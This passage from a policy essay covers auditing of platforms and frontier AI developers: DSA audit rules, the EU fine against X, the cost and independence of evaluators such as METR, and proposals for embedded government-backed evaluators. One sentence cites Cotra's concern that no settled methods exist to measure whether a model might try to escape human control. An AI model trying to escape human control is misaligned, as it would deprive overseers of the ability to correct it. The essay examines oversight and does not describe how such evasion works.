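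A law can specify who may audit without defining what counts as passing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) criticises AI audit laws for focusing on auditors' independence and leaving procedures largely open. It credits the DSA with rules on who can be an auditor, but finds no consensus on how to perform an audit. The Commission has issued supplementary rules on methods, but an auditor must still judge whether a platform's measures against "systemic risks" are reasonable and effective.

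The first audit reports came out in late 2024. The best-known penalty under the Act came from a separate Commission investigation, which began before any of the audits was public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue ticks, its advertising archive and its obstacles to researchers. Anyone who used the ticks or the archive could see the first two faults. A compulsory audit is therefore one check among several, and a platform can't escape the others by hiring a lenient auditor.

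### Few companies and few auditors

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, few enough to make close inspection affordable. METR's 11-week assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at ten companies would take about six person-years, compared with almost 10,000 at the 16,231 websites where Bouhoula and colleagues found a "reject" button. METR covered only one subject, so a full inspection would cost several times more, but that would still be a small expense for companies of this size.

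The small number of companies also makes auditors dependent on each one, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), an analysis of the draft DSA. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 0.2% for an auditor with 500. An evaluator of frontier models that refuses payment avoids that pressure but still needs access, and losing access to one of the few developers could be worse than losing a fee. METR is at least well funded. In August it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months.

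Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company, or if strict safeguards prevent conflicts of interest when the company pays. They also separate auditors who test a system themselves from those who check the company's own tests. Checking is cheaper, and they prefer it partly because auditors can't easily judge their own testing impartially. But they admit that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Transluce's pilot mostly involves checking, while Apollo and METR will also run their own experiments.

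An embedded team could become a surface sign, like a CE marking. A company could point to the evaluators in its offices, and most people would assume that the evaluators had approved its models. Few would read which questions the evaluators had been unable to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has the more basic worry that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Even an honest auditor with full access would still be reporting a personal judgement, so Cotra wants the evidence to be public.

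That would conflict with the commercial secrecy behind Anthropic's redactions, but a government could at least take away the company's power over the auditor, using bank supervision as a model. The US agency that supervises national banks gets most of its money from fees the banks pay, but a bank cannot choose its examiner or withhold the fee after a bad report. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
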